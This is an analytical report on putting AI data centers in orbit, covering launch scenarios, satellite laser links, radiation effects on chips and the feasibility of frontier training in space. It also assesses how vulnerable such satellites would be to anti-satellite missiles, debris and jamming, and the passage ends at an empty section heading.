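Forethought describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, SpaceX can't rapidly reuse Starships until mid-2030, and about 1,095 launches in 2031 put 4 gigawatts of data centers in orbit. In the fast one, rapid reuse begins in 2027, and up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought is especially unsure of these dates. It expects orbit to hold little of the world's AI computing before 2030, but much of the capacity that companies build in the 2030s could go there. BCG thinks orbital data centers could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years and could have 10 to 15 percent of the market by 2040.

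Starship had flown 15 times by November 2026, up from Forethought's count of 11 early in the year. Launching a gigawatt of data center capacity would take roughly 100 to 300 flights. American regulators currently allow Starship 145 launches a year, which Forethought equates to about half a gigawatt. Forethought suspects that by the time launches are cheap, SpaceX will be limited more by the supply of chips than by the supply of rockets.

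A government could not move its AI program into orbit, out of reach of attack, in the next two or three years. In Forethought's slow scenario, all the computing in orbit in 2031 would just match the low end of Epoch AI's forecast for a single training run in 2030. In the fast scenario, there would be more than enough power, but it would be spread over thousands of satellites that would have to work as one computer.

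## Training a frontier model in orbit

About 8,300 of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would supply a gigawatt, and each would carry roughly one rack of chips. To train a model together, they would have to average their gradients after every step, like racks in a building. A modern rack on land can send 28.8 terabits a second to other racks. The laser links sold for satellites today carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, so even the fastest would give a rack about 1/300 of the capacity it has on land.

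### Why shorter links are faster

Google's Project Suncatcher would fly the satellites very close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometers, a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope has a radius of at least 95 meters, so a receiver of the same size catches only about 1.6 millionths of a watt of the 5 watts sent (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025).

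The transceivers that connect racks on land are much faster, but a set of 24 channels must receive about 240 microwatts. Halving the distance quadruples the received power, which is sufficient at about 300 kilometers. At that distance, the 24 channels carry 9.6 terabits a second, close to the 10 that Google thinks each link needs.

Over a few kilometers the beam barely spreads, so several smaller telescopes, each with its own beam, can fit in the same 10-centimeter opening. The last two rows of the table assume that every beam carries all 24 channels.

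| Distance between satellites | Beams | Terabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,400 km (Starlink today) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Up to about 300 km | 1 | 9.6 |
| 1.25 km | 4 | 38 |
| 0.32 km | 16 | 154 |

At about a kilometer, a satellite could therefore match a rack on land. So far Google has tested the idea only on a laboratory bench. Across a short gap, off-the-shelf parts sent 800 gigabits a second each way (1.6 terabits in total), a twelfth of what one 24-channel beam would carry.

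### Flying 81 satellites as one computer

Google's example cluster has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometers, all within a kilometer of its center. Orbits of the same size take the same time, even if some are slightly more oval. Each satellite can therefore drift ahead, up, back and down relative to the center and return to its starting place once per orbit without using its thrusters. The cluster changes shape twice per orbit, and the distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 meters.

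Earth's equatorial bulge would slowly pull this pattern apart. Google calculates that a small change to the cluster's proportions would reduce the drift to less than 3 meters a second per year for a satellite a kilometer from the center, which thrusters could easily correct. Uneven air drag would add to the drift. Google concludes that the formation would need only a modest amount of extra fuel, but nobody has flown a formation like this.

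An AI1 satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long, so the gap between two of them could be less than 30 meters if their centers were 100 meters apart. According to Forethought, about a fifth of spacecraft failures involve the system that keeps a satellite pointing the right way. A satellite that lost control could hit its neighbors, and debris from one collision could cause others.

Google has not said how much power each satellite would have. If each supplied 120 kilowatts like AI1, the cluster would have 9.7 megawatts, enough for about 3,600 modern chips. Each of Meta's copies of a model took up thousands of chips, so a cluster might hold about one copy of a frontier model. Reaching a gigawatt would take 103 clusters.

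More satellites may fit in a cluster. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a formation of 367 satellites within the same one-kilometer radius. The formation is tilted by 60 degrees, which makes the satellites circle the center at fixed distances from one another, like points on a turning wheel. But satellites more than 38 meters across would shade each other's solar panels. By the same geometry, satellites as long as AI1 would have to be about 190 meters apart, so only about 100 would fit.

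A large cluster's network would become congested if satellites were linked only to their neighbors, so Pénot and Balakrishnan also tested a design in which some satellites carry switches instead of AI chips, as in a data center network on land. They found enough unobstructed lines of sight to build it, but with 12 links per switch, about 45 percent of the 367 satellites would have to be switches. They did not examine whether the links could be fast enough.

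### How much slower training would be

Van Berkel, of Eindhoven University of Technology, is much more pessimistic. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares a gigawatt data center on land with 8,000 satellites, each linked to its four or six nearest neighbors by 100-gigabit lasers. The land site has a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 terabytes a second, while the satellites have 10 terabytes a second with six neighbors each and about 2 with four. Van Berkel estimates that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much as on land, though he calls his model crude.

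The estimate depends heavily on how much computing the chips do between exchanges. Van Berkel assumes a model with a trillion weights that processes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step, which comes to 500,000 calculations per byte exchanged. A gigawatt site on land would finish each step's calculations in 3 milliseconds, so it would have to exchange gradients more than 300 times a second.

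Real training steps seem to be much longer. The AI load on the utility Dominion's grid rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run has 72 trillion weights and five-second steps, or about 230 times as much computing per byte as van Berkel assumes. The table applies his formula to both cases.

| Network for one gigawatt | Hours of exchange per hour of computing, van Berkel's steps | Epoch AI's steps |
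|---|---|---|
| Data center on land | 0.14 | 0.0006 |
| Satellites, six neighbors, 100 gigabits a second | 400 | 1.7 |
| Satellites, four neighbors, 100 gigabits a second | 1,800 | 7.7 |
| Satellites, six neighbors, 10 terabits a second | 4 | 0.02 |
| Satellites, four neighbors, 10 terabits a second | 18 | 0.08 |

Today's lasers are too slow in either case, since the chips would spend most of their time waiting. With the links Google proposes, the delay might be only a few percent if the steps are long. The true figures would be somewhat worse, because the usual method of adding up gradients on such a network sends the data across its middle two or three times. The table also assumes that each satellite holds a full copy of the model. If a copy needs a whole cluster, its satellites must exchange data throughout each step, which makes fast links within the cluster even more important.

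The 8,000 satellites could fly in several clusters instead of one formation. Each cluster could hold its own copy of the model and use DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's low-communication training method, to combine its results with the other clusters' every 500 steps. Ordinary links between clusters would then be enough. For a model with two trillion weights, each exchange would take about five minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second laser, while the 500 steps between exchanges would take 42 minutes at five seconds each.

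Training a model across 103 clusters would take two to three times as much computing as training an equally good one at a single site, by rough interpolation between Epoch AI's small-model estimates for 8 sites and for 10,000. A gigawatt in orbit might therefore do the work of 400 megawatts on land.

### Starcloud's docked station

Starcloud's design avoids laser links between computers by joining their containers together. In *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), the company describes containers of about 300 racks that plug into a central spine. One port on each container would carry power, cooling and up to thousands of optical fiber pairs. All the containers would be within a few hundred meters of one another, so the network could resemble one on land.

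The docked station's large containers would also need less radiation shielding per chip than small ones, because a container's volume grows faster than its surface. Starcloud would replace whole containers as they aged, and expects the cooling and power systems to last about 15 years.

Rockets would have to deliver the parts of a single large data center, and robots or astronauts would have to assemble them. Google's researchers prefer separate satellites partly because one large structure would be heavier and less able to dodge debris. Starcloud's launch figures also look optimistic. A rocket carrying 300 racks in a 100-ton payload would have about 330 kilograms for each rack, including its share of the container, coolant and shielding. The company says fewer than 100 launches could deliver the containers for five gigawatts, but at its own figure of 40 megawatts per launch, that would take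 125 launches, plus a similar number for the solar panels and radiators.

### Radiation

Radiation damages chips gradually and can also flip individual bits, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Google tested both effects by firing a proton beam at Trillium, one of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for its own data centers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rad a year in Suncatcher's orbit, or 750 rad in five years. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.)

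The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested on a single chip. Gradual damage therefore looks manageable at 650 kilometers, although the sample was small.

The radiation dose is higher in higher orbits. Forethought estimates 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 kilometers with the same shielding, so the memory of a chip like Trillium could start to behave irregularly within one or two years. SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space all have plans that include orbits at 800 kilometers or above. Extra shielding would reduce the dose at modest cost. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimeter shell would cost about $200,000 at $500 per kilogram, compared with about $9 million for the chips inside.

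Bit flips are a bigger problem for training than for inference. Trillium gave a wrong result without warning (silent data corruption) about once per 17 rad, which in orbit means about nine times a year per chip. Google considers this rate probably acceptable for inference. If a chip answers one request a second, it makes about one error in 3 million requests (Forethought quotes one in 10 million). During inference, an error spoils one answer, but in training the chips average their gradients, so a badly wrong number from one chip can change every copy of the model.

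On land, silent corruption caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, or about six in 54 days, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). At Trillium's rate, the same number of chips in orbit would produce about 21,000 silent errors in that time. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Meta's six include only errors that stopped the job, and most silent errors probably do little harm.

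Experiments suggest that some hardware faults can seriously damage training. In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues simulated permanent chip defects, rather than random flips from radiation, in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare faults, but at moderate rates, faults in certain parts of the chip or in certain number formats could ruin the training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) studied temporary faults and found that some of these could also damage training, but its largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

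Trillium's memory also had errors that its correction system detected but could not repair, and these stopped the test. They occurred about once per 44 rad, which in orbit would be about 3.4 times a year per chip. A gigawatt of computing, with 370,000 chips, would have about 3,500 such stops a day. At the rates Meta has recorded on land, it would have 100 to 175 interruptions a day from all causes. A cluster holding one copy of the model would have about 34 of these stops a day. Meta has kept the delay to three minutes by restarting only the affected copy, and with that delay the cluster would lose about 7 percent of its time. If every stop halted the whole run, the run would make almost no progress.

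Forethought does not expect bit flips to be a serious obstacle, and suggests stronger error-correcting codes, which take up more memory. But it assumes only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, and Google's measurements imply a rate at least 34 times as high for its Trillium chips. Google says the effect on training needs further study.

### Chips that nobody can replace

If 9 percent of the surviving chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, the share left after five years is

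0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.62

An owner who wanted a full gigawatt in the fifth year without launching replacements would have to start with 1.6 gigawatts. A cluster of 81 satellites would lose the equivalent of about 7 satellites in the first year and 30 in five years. A cluster that began with just enough chips for one copy of a model would fall short after the first losses, so it would need spares from the start.

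The 9 percent annual loss comes from Meta's experience with Llama 3. At that rate, about 220 of Meta's 16,384 chips would have failed in 54 days, so Forethought seems to count about half of the 419 interruptions as dead chips. Some of those chips may have needed only a restart. If 73 percent did, as in the study of 256 chips mentioned earlier, the annual loss would be 2.4 percent. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, the loss would be 17 percent.

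| Chips lost per year | Left after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 17% | 83% | 57% | 39% |

Chips could fail more or less often in orbit than on the ground. Orbit has no dust or humidity, and Starcloud points to the low failure rate of Microsoft's sealed servers on the seabed. But the chips must survive accelerations of up to 10 times gravity during launch, and then years of radiation. Starcloud's containers could be replaced, but this would be of limited help because each would hold about 15,000 chips, most of which would still work when the owner discarded the container.

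### Whether orbit will be used for training

Forethought thinks that inference suits orbit but that limited bandwidth will probably keep frontier training on the ground, at least early on. It would reconsider if someone demonstrated fast enough links. Van Berkel thinks that cost-effective frontier training in orbit within two or three years is "not credible" and that even ten years looks optimistic.

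Companies are more hopeful, but their claims are often not about training. Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, which could be true even if satellites only ran inference. Starcloud did argue for training in a 2024 paper, predicting that models such as GPT-6 would need a five-gigawatt cluster, which it said no existing power grid could supply. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and the largest AI data center in operation has a capacity of about one gigawatt. Philip Johnston, who co-wrote the paper, now expects inference to come first, according to *Greetings, Earthlings*, Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with him.

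Most recent research on training across satellites is about models much smaller than frontier models. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey, covers methods that let satellites and ground stations train a model together with little power and bandwidth. In *SatDL* (2026), satellites learn from data such as their own images, which would take too long to send to Earth. *OrbitWeaver* (2026) is closer to frontier training because it plans jobs for formations of AI satellites. It notes that two jobs on separate chips can still compete for the same laser links.

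Inference may need fast links too. Van Berkel expects a single satellite to be able to serve a model, but Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) write in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* that serving a frontier model efficiently to many users may take several satellites working together.

Tests in orbit are at a very early stage. Starcloud's single H100 has trained nanoGPT, a tiny language model, according to *SpaceMoE* (2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that Google launched a Suncatcher prototype with four TPUs on 1 October 2026. At the end of the month, the prototype returned the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit, according to Beals (2026) in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. Google can use the prototype to test how the chips cope with launch, heat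 and radiation, but testing a formation and the links within it requires more than one satellite.

Satellites could contribute to frontier training sooner by doing the parts that resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, they could run the model on problems and send its attempts to a data center on land, which would use them to update the model. If the work were divided as it was for INTELLECT-2, about 80 percent of the computing could move to orbit. But the run would still stop if an attacker destroyed the data center on land.

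## Attacks on computing satellites

Some people see orbit as a refuge from attack. They start from the fear behind MAIM, that a state falling behind in AI might strike its rival's data centers, and argue that a strike would not be worth trying if the leading state scattered its AI infrastructure across the Earth and eventually beyond it. A stronger version of the claim is that data centers will go to space mainly for protection from missiles, not for land, energy or cooling. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote in 2026 that vulnerabilities like those Iran exposed in the Gulf had made orbital data centers look attractive. NSDPI also lists physical separation among their benefits.

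A computing satellite in low Earth orbit is safer than a building in Dubai from a militia or a regional power. Iran's drones could not have reached it, and it has no undersea cable for an anchor to cut. The few states that can reach orbit are a greater threat. Against them, a satellite has none of the air-defense missiles, fighter patrols or thick concrete that can protect a data center on land.

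### Why satellites are easy to find

A satellite has almost no protection at the first three steps of the targeting chain, because attackers can easily find, identify and locate it.

The US military publishes the orbits of thousands of objects on a public website, and several companies sell more detailed tracking. Nearly all of the 13 countries in the Secure World Foundation's yearly survey of anti-satellite weapons can track satellites to some degree, according to *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion between analysts from the foundation and CSIS, a Washington think tank. China has a network of ground sensors and at least ten satellites that watch other satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*.

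Public tracking data goes out of date when a satellite changes course. Clayton Swope of CSIS compared relying on this data to tracking an airliner by assuming it will keep flying in the direction it took off. A state with its own radars can locate the satellite again after it moves.

Identifying a computing satellite should also be easy. SpaceX had to tell regulators which altitudes it wanted to use, and its AI1 satellites would be large and have warm radiators. The radiators would cool down if the chips stopped, so a rival with a good infrared sensor nearby could probably tell whether the satellite was working, which would help it confirm the damage after an attack.

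The satellite could spoil an attacker's aim by changing course, but an interceptor missile takes only 5 to 15 minutes to reach low Earth orbit. Suppose a two-tonne AI1 satellite has electric thrusters that push with 0.2 newtons, a typical figure for the kind that Starlink satellites use. In 15 minutes it could move

½ × (0.2 ÷ 2,100) × 900² = 39 meters

from where it would otherwise have been, about half its own length. Its location uncertainty would be 0.005 square kilometers, less than a soccer field, compared with 270 square kilometers for a ship that sailed at 20 knots for the same time. The interceptor also has its own sensor and can correct its aim.

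### Missiles

An interceptor missile climbs to the satellite's altitude and rams it. Four countries have conducted destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons: the United States from 1959, the Soviet Union from 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019. China's test destroyed one of its own old weather satellites, and the U.S. Space Force says the system has since become an operational weapon. In November 2021 Russia hit a dead Soviet satellite and broke it into about 1,500 pieces large enough to track.

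Nobody has shot down another country's satellite in a war. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* found that armed forces in current conflicts have used only non-destructive counterspace methods, such as jamming.

An owner could put its satellites in higher orbits, which missiles take longer to reach. A missile needs several hours to reach geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, and China's proven missiles reach only low orbits. But US intelligence thinks China probably intends to build missiles that can reach geostationary orbit, and a Chinese launch in 2013 reached 30,000 kilometers. A computing satellite would also receive far more radiation in most higher orbits, and would cost more to launch.

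### Satellites that approach other satellites

A state can also send a satellite close to another to ram, grab, jam or fire at it. According to Stein's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute history of Russian anti-satellite programs, the Soviet Union had such a weapon in service from 1978 to 1993. It tracked its target by radar and exploded nearby.

More recent systems are harder to classify, because a satellite that can repair another can also damage it. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way in geostationary orbit. By the US Space Force's count, Russia has put probable prototypes of orbital weapons into low Earth orbit five times since 2017, the latest four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. In May 2026 four Russian satellites used a lot of fuel to move close to a commercial radar satellite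 that supplies Ukraine with images.

Swope is most concerned when a satellite enters the same orbital plane as a potential target, because it then needs little fuel to close in. This is a weakness of the dawn-dusk orbit, where satellites fly in nearly the same plane and a hostile satellite in a slightly lower orbit would drift past one after another. If the targets were in different planes, the attacker would soon run out of fuel moving between them.

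Such attacks are slow, however. SJ-21 took four to six days to move its target. Fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites had demonstrated the necessary maneuvers by 2025, according to "The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space" by Burdette, a political scientist at RAND. An attacker could save time by placing its satellites beside their targets before a crisis, but the targets' owner would probably notice.

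### Lasers, microwaves and jamming

China and Russia have ground-based lasers that can dazzle or blind a satellite's cameras. Russia has deployed its system, Peresvet, to five missile divisions since 2018. These lasers are less of a threat to an orbital data center than to a spy satellite, since a data center doesn't need to take pictures. But it does need light sensors to receive laser links and orient itself, and a laser might interfere with those.

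The Space Force thinks China could have lasers strong enough to damage a satellite's structure by the mid-to-late 2020s. A satellite like AI1, whose radiators would already run near their limit, might be unable to shed much of the extra heat. But a ground laser can hit only one satellite at a time, and only in clear skies during the few minutes when the satellite passes overhead. According to Forethought, American intelligence also believes China is working on microwave weapons, which could disable electronics without creating debris.

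Jamming is the most common attack on satellite services. It drowns out the radio signals between satellites and the ground. Russia can jam these signals in both directions, and Iran can persistently disrupt commercial signals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). China has probably developed significant jamming abilities, but there is no public evidence that it has used them in military operations.

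Iran jammed Starlink in 2026 with a combination of radio noise and false GPS signals, and at the worst point more than 80 percent of the data was lost. SpaceX changed its software and cut the loss to about 10 percent in some areas, but it did not fully restore the service. A jammer has to stay within sight of the satellites or users it wants to disrupt, so it affects one region at a time. About 11 Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any moment, by one estimate that Burdette cites, and a jammer aimed at the satellites would have to track all of them.

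Jamming would interrupt inference for customers near the jammer but do little to stop training. Satellites in a training cluster would exchange data by laser, which radio noise does not affect, and they could go for long periods without contact with the ground. Some Russian military writers have proposed launching jamming satellites into the same orbits as Starlink, where each could disrupt a string of Starlink satellites, but this too would mostly affect radio links.

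### A nuclear burst

A nuclear explosion in space could disable thousands of satellites. It would damage those nearby immediately and leave a belt of trapped radiation that would harm others for months. In 1962, the United States' Starfish Prime test exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers up, and the radiation disabled several satellites over the following months.

The Space Force says Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. Stein thinks the growth of American constellations explains Russia's interest. Shooting down a few large spy satellites made sense in the Cold War, but no one can shoot down thousands of small ones quickly. Stein says a single nuclear weapon could "take LEO [low Earth orbit] off the board", including Russia's own satellites. Russia has also launched a satellite into an unusual orbit at the edge of LEO, perhaps to test electronics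 under heavy radiation. The satellite appears to have failed.

In Google's radiation tests, the memory of its Trillium chip began to behave irregularly at a dose that a shielded chip in Suncatcher's orbit would normally take about 13 years to absorb. If a nuclear burst raised the yearly dose a hundredfold, the chip would reach that dose in about seven weeks. The hundredfold figure is only illustrative, since the real increase would depend on the weapon, its altitude and the shielding. Solar panels, which have much less protection, might fail first.

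China seems less interested in this option. Burdette finds little evidence that it is seriously considering using nuclear weapons in space, which would mean starting a nuclear war, and cites research finding that Chinese doctrine increasingly favors limited, selective attacks on satellites.

### Interceptors against satellites

The strongest argument for orbit as a refuge is that an attacker would have to shoot down too many satellites. Forethought's cost estimates for a gigawatt in orbit, divided among about 8,300 AI1 satellites, work out to $3.6 million to $5.8 million each, including about $3.1 million for chips. Forethought puts the cost of an interceptor at tens of millions of dollars, so the attacker would spend several times as much on each satellite as its owner would lose.

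Burdette's figures are less favorable to the satellite owner. China's main interceptor is reportedly based on a family of ballistic missiles that cost perhaps $5 million to $11 million each. Forethought's estimate of satellite costs also depends on launches becoming much cheaper. At today's prices, launching a two-tonne satellite would cost roughly $3 million, so the owner would lose more with each hit.

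The table shows what the attack costs if the attacker needs one interceptor per satellite and what it costs if one interceptor can disable a whole cluster of 81 satellites, the size in Google's example. In both cases, every interceptor hits its target.

| Price of an interceptor | 8,300 interceptors, one per satellite | 103 interceptors, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $42 billion | $0.5 billion |
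| $11 million | $91 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $30 million | $249 billion | $3.1 billion |

With one interceptor per satellite, the cheapest attack costs about as much as the satellites. A great power that thought its survival was at stake might pay that, but it would also need to build 8,300 interceptors. Nobody outside China knows how many interceptors China has, and Burdette doubts that the number has kept up with the growth in satellites.

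The time an attack would take protects the satellites' owner more than its cost does. In the 1970s the US military aimed for 6 to 10 interceptions a week. Burdette calculates that even at ten a day, destroying SpaceX's satellites, of which there were about 6,900 in 2024, would take almost two years. At that rate, an attacker would need 830 days to destroy 8,300 satellites, and a 100-day training run would lose about 12 percent of them.

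If one interceptor could disable a cluster, the same campaign would take 11 days. The value of dispersal therefore depends on how far the damage from a single hit spreads.

### What one hit would do to a training cluster

If an interceptor broke up one satellite in a tight formation like Google's, the fragments would fly out through the rest.

A rough calculation shows how dangerous this would be. If the fragments spread evenly in all directions, the share that hits a neighboring satellite is

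area of the neighbor ÷ (4π × distance²)

The satellite that Russia destroyed in 2021 weighed around two tonnes, about the same as AI1, so 1,500 trackable fragments is a reasonable guess for AI1. The number of hits on a neighboring satellite depends on which way it faces. In a dawn-dusk orbit, panels that face the Sun would be nearly edge-on to the rest of the cluster. The last column assumes that only the radiators are exposed.

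| Distance to the neighbor | Hits if 600 m² of panels are face-on | Hits if only 110 m² of radiators are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 200 meters | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 kilometer | 0.07 | 0.01 |

A hit from a trackable fragment, usually at least ten centimeters long, would probably disable the satellite. A breakup also creates about 50 times as many pieces longer than one centimeter, according to a formula NASA uses to model collisions. A satellite a kilometer away would have about an even chance of being struck by one of them, even with only its radiators exposed. A piece that small would not always do serious harm, but could puncture a radiator and drain the coolant.

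The danger would continue after the first few seconds, because each fragment enters its own orbit, which passes back through the point where the satellite broke up. The surviving satellites pass through the same point about every 98 minutes.

These estimates are crude. Real fragments do not spread evenly, and AI1 would consist mostly of thin panels, so it might produce fewer heavy pieces than an old Soviet satellite. An interceptor that hit only a panel might do little more than leave a hole. But an 81-satellite cluster that holds one copy of a model would have to stop training once it lost more satellites than it had spares.

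An owner could reduce the risk by spreading the cluster out. At ten kilometers, a neighboring satellite would take 1/10,000 as many debris hits as at 100 meters. But each laser link would then carry only about a third of what a rack on land can send, so the added protection would slow training.

Starcloud's docked station would be even more exposed. Each of its containers would hold about $1 billion of chips, and a single spine would join them, so a few interceptors might destroy a gigawatt of computing capacity. In 2017 the American general John Hyten called the military's large, expensive satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". For that reason, the US armed forces have been replacing some of them with hundreds of small ones. The best designs for training in orbit would concentrate the value in one place again.

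### Debris that stays in orbit

Debris would also harm satellites that had nothing to do with the attack. According to the Secure World Foundation, American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have created 6,904 pieces of catalogued debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. A year earlier, the foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) listed 6,851 pieces, with 2,920 still in orbit. Allowing for the 53 new entries, about 200 pieces, or 7 percent, fell out of orbit in a year. At that rate, half of the remaining debris would be gone in ten years, but the lowest pieces fall first, so the rest will probably last longer.

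At 500 kilometers, thin air slows debris enough to bring most of it down within years, but at 800 kilometers, an altitude SpaceX's license allows, it can stay up for many decades.

Intercepting ten satellites a day would create about 15,000 trackable pieces of debris on the first day, more than twice as many as all past tests combined, and 1.5 million after 100 days. Long before then, the debris itself would be destroying satellites. This could start a cascade called the Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions until nobody can safely use that band of altitudes.

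An attacker willing to accept a cascade of debris collisions would need fewer than 8,300 interceptors. Forethought warns that a reckless state, or one with few satellites of its own, could threaten to release debris into a band of orbits and destroy many data centers at once. The sun-synchronous orbits that suit data centers already have some of the most debris.

The ordinary risk from debris is much smaller. Starlink satellites have spent a total of about 27,000 years in orbit without a confirmed failure from a debris strike. If there were no such failures, the true rate is probably below one per 9,000 satellites a year, or less than one loss a year in a gigawatt of data centers. AI1 satellites would be bigger targets, so they might fail somewhat more often. At the same rate, SpaceX's full million satellites could have up to about 110 losses a year. Each loss could add to the debris, and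 controllers would have far more traffic to manage than today's 15,000 or so active satellites. Forethought does not expect a cascade of collisions to prevent large orbital data centers, but thinks that operators would need better traffic control and eventually a way to clean up debris.

### How the owner could respond

An owner's most promising defense is to keep launching satellites. Based on SpaceX's figures for their weight, a Starship could carry about 70 to 87 AI1 satellites, so one flight a week would replace the losses from ten interceptions a day. In practice launches, the US military cut the time from receiving an order to launching a satellite from 21 days in 2021 to 27 hours in 2023. The chips for ten satellites would cost about $31 million, which a large AI company could afford every day for months. But the new satellites would have to fly into the debris of the destroyed ones.

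Maneuvering protects satellites well from debris but poorly from missiles. SpaceX's satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, mostly with hours or days of warning, which is long enough for a weak thruster to shift an orbit. A missile attack gives only minutes of warning. Maneuvering may help more against a hostile satellite that takes days to approach.

France, Germany, India and Japan have started or considered programs for "bodyguard" satellites, which would stay near valuable satellites and fend off attackers, according to *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026). Nobody has shown how well they would work. They would be more practical for guarding a hundred clusters than thousands of separate satellites, and might do little against a fast interceptor.

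Golden Dome, the missile defense system the United States is developing, could include armed satellites that shoot at rising missiles. These might also protect American data centers in orbit, though that is not their purpose. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation points out that weapons aimed down at missiles can also be aimed up, so they would threaten other countries' satellites. If China or Russia built a similar system, that country would have another weapon to use against orbital data centers.

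The owner could also launch decoys. Based on Forethought's figures, a satellite with the usual panels and radiators but no chips would cost between $0.6 million and $2.7 million. Simple heaters could keep its radiators as warm as those of a real data center. If half the satellites were decoys, an attacker that could not recognize them would waste half its interceptors. Decoys would add little protection to a tight cluster, where a hit on any satellite, including a decoy, endangers the others.

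### Whether an attacker would hold back

An attacker may hesitate to destroy a satellite because the debris would also damage its own satellites. Samson thinks this is one reason no country has used destructive weapons in orbit. China had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026, according to the Space Force, and it has begun two large constellations to compete with Starlink. If it attacked American data centers in orbit with missiles, it would endanger the satellites it uses to find American ships.

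Swope fears that Russia might be willing to ruin space for everyone because it has less invested there. Russia launched only 17 rockets in 2025, compared with an average of at least 26 a year between 1995 and 2015. Russian officials have also said that commercial satellites used for military purposes may become legitimate targets. Those could include a data center whose owner sells computing to the US military.

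Fear of debris is least likely to deter an attack in the case that matters most to MAIM. A government that believed its rival was months away from an unbeatable AI might accept losing some satellites. It could also start with weapons that leave little debris, such as lasers, jammers or a satellite that pushes its target out of position.

The Lowy Institute points out that debris from an attack would threaten uninvolved satellites for years, including those used for weather forecasts and disaster response. This gives other countries a reason to oppose one, but it also makes a war over orbital data centers more damaging than one over data centers on land.

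### Lessons from military satellites

Burdette argues that in a war over Taiwan, China could probably disrupt the US military's use of space but not prevent it, contrary to the common view that American satellites are easy targets. He agrees that defending any single satellite in low Earth orbit is very difficult. China's missile launchers can move, and the radars that guide the missiles are also part of its nuclear warning system, so attacking the radars could be dangerous. But a network of hundreds or thousands of satellites can lose many and still work.

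His conclusion applies well to inference. A satellite that answers requests by itself resembles a Starlink satellite that relays messages. If an attacker destroys 12 percent of the satellites, the owner loses about 12 percent of its capacity and sends requests to the remaining satellites. An attacker with few interceptors might not think an attack worthwhile.

Spreading computing power across many satellites protects frontier training much less, because the satellites have to work together. A single large formation would cost as much as thousands of satellites but be as vulnerable as one. Separate clusters that used a low-communication method such as DiLoCo would do better. With 103 clusters, each hit would remove about 1 percent of the owner's computing power. But an attacker could destroy all the clusters with a modest stock of interceptors, and splitting a training run among so many would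 waste much of their computing power even without an attack.

Burdette is also judging whether satellites can support a war that might be decided in weeks. A training run takes longer, which gives the attacker more time. He warns that China could develop cheaper interceptors, perhaps launched in salvos from high-flying aircraft. Fear of debris and escalation would then be the main thing holding China back.

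### Harder to steal from, easier to destroy

Forethought concludes that an orbital data center would be much harder to steal data from than one on land, but easier to destroy. It finds orbit better for protecting a model's weights from theft and worse for computing that has to stay available.

The case that satellites protect against theft is fairly strong. No technician or visitor can plug a device into a satellite, and insiders and physical access are among the hardest threats to stop on land. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to resist the best-equipped states. No existing data center meets that level, and a task force that studied the problem thinks building one that does would take at least five years and a lot of government help.

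An owner could launch the satellites without model weights on board, then train a model in orbit or send up the weights by encrypted link, and never send the weights back down. Only customers whom the satellites could serve would then be able to use the model. A spy or hacker could still tamper with the chips before launch or attack the control systems on the ground. Starcloud's station would be less protected, because it needs docking ports so that its containers can be replaced.

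Better protection against theft could make an attack more likely. A satellite with no staff and few ways in would block some of the lower rungs of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder, such as spying, but its owner could do little to defend it against an interceptor. A rival determined to stop a training run might therefore turn to force sooner in orbit than on land.

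## Dependence on land and the political cost of an attack

A rival that wants to stop a data center on the seabed, on a ship or in orbit can attack something on land that the computers need, or spy on and hack the company that runs them, instead of striking the data center itself. A direct strike would have political consequences, but they may be smaller than those of striking a campus in the owner's home country.

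### What remote data centers need on land

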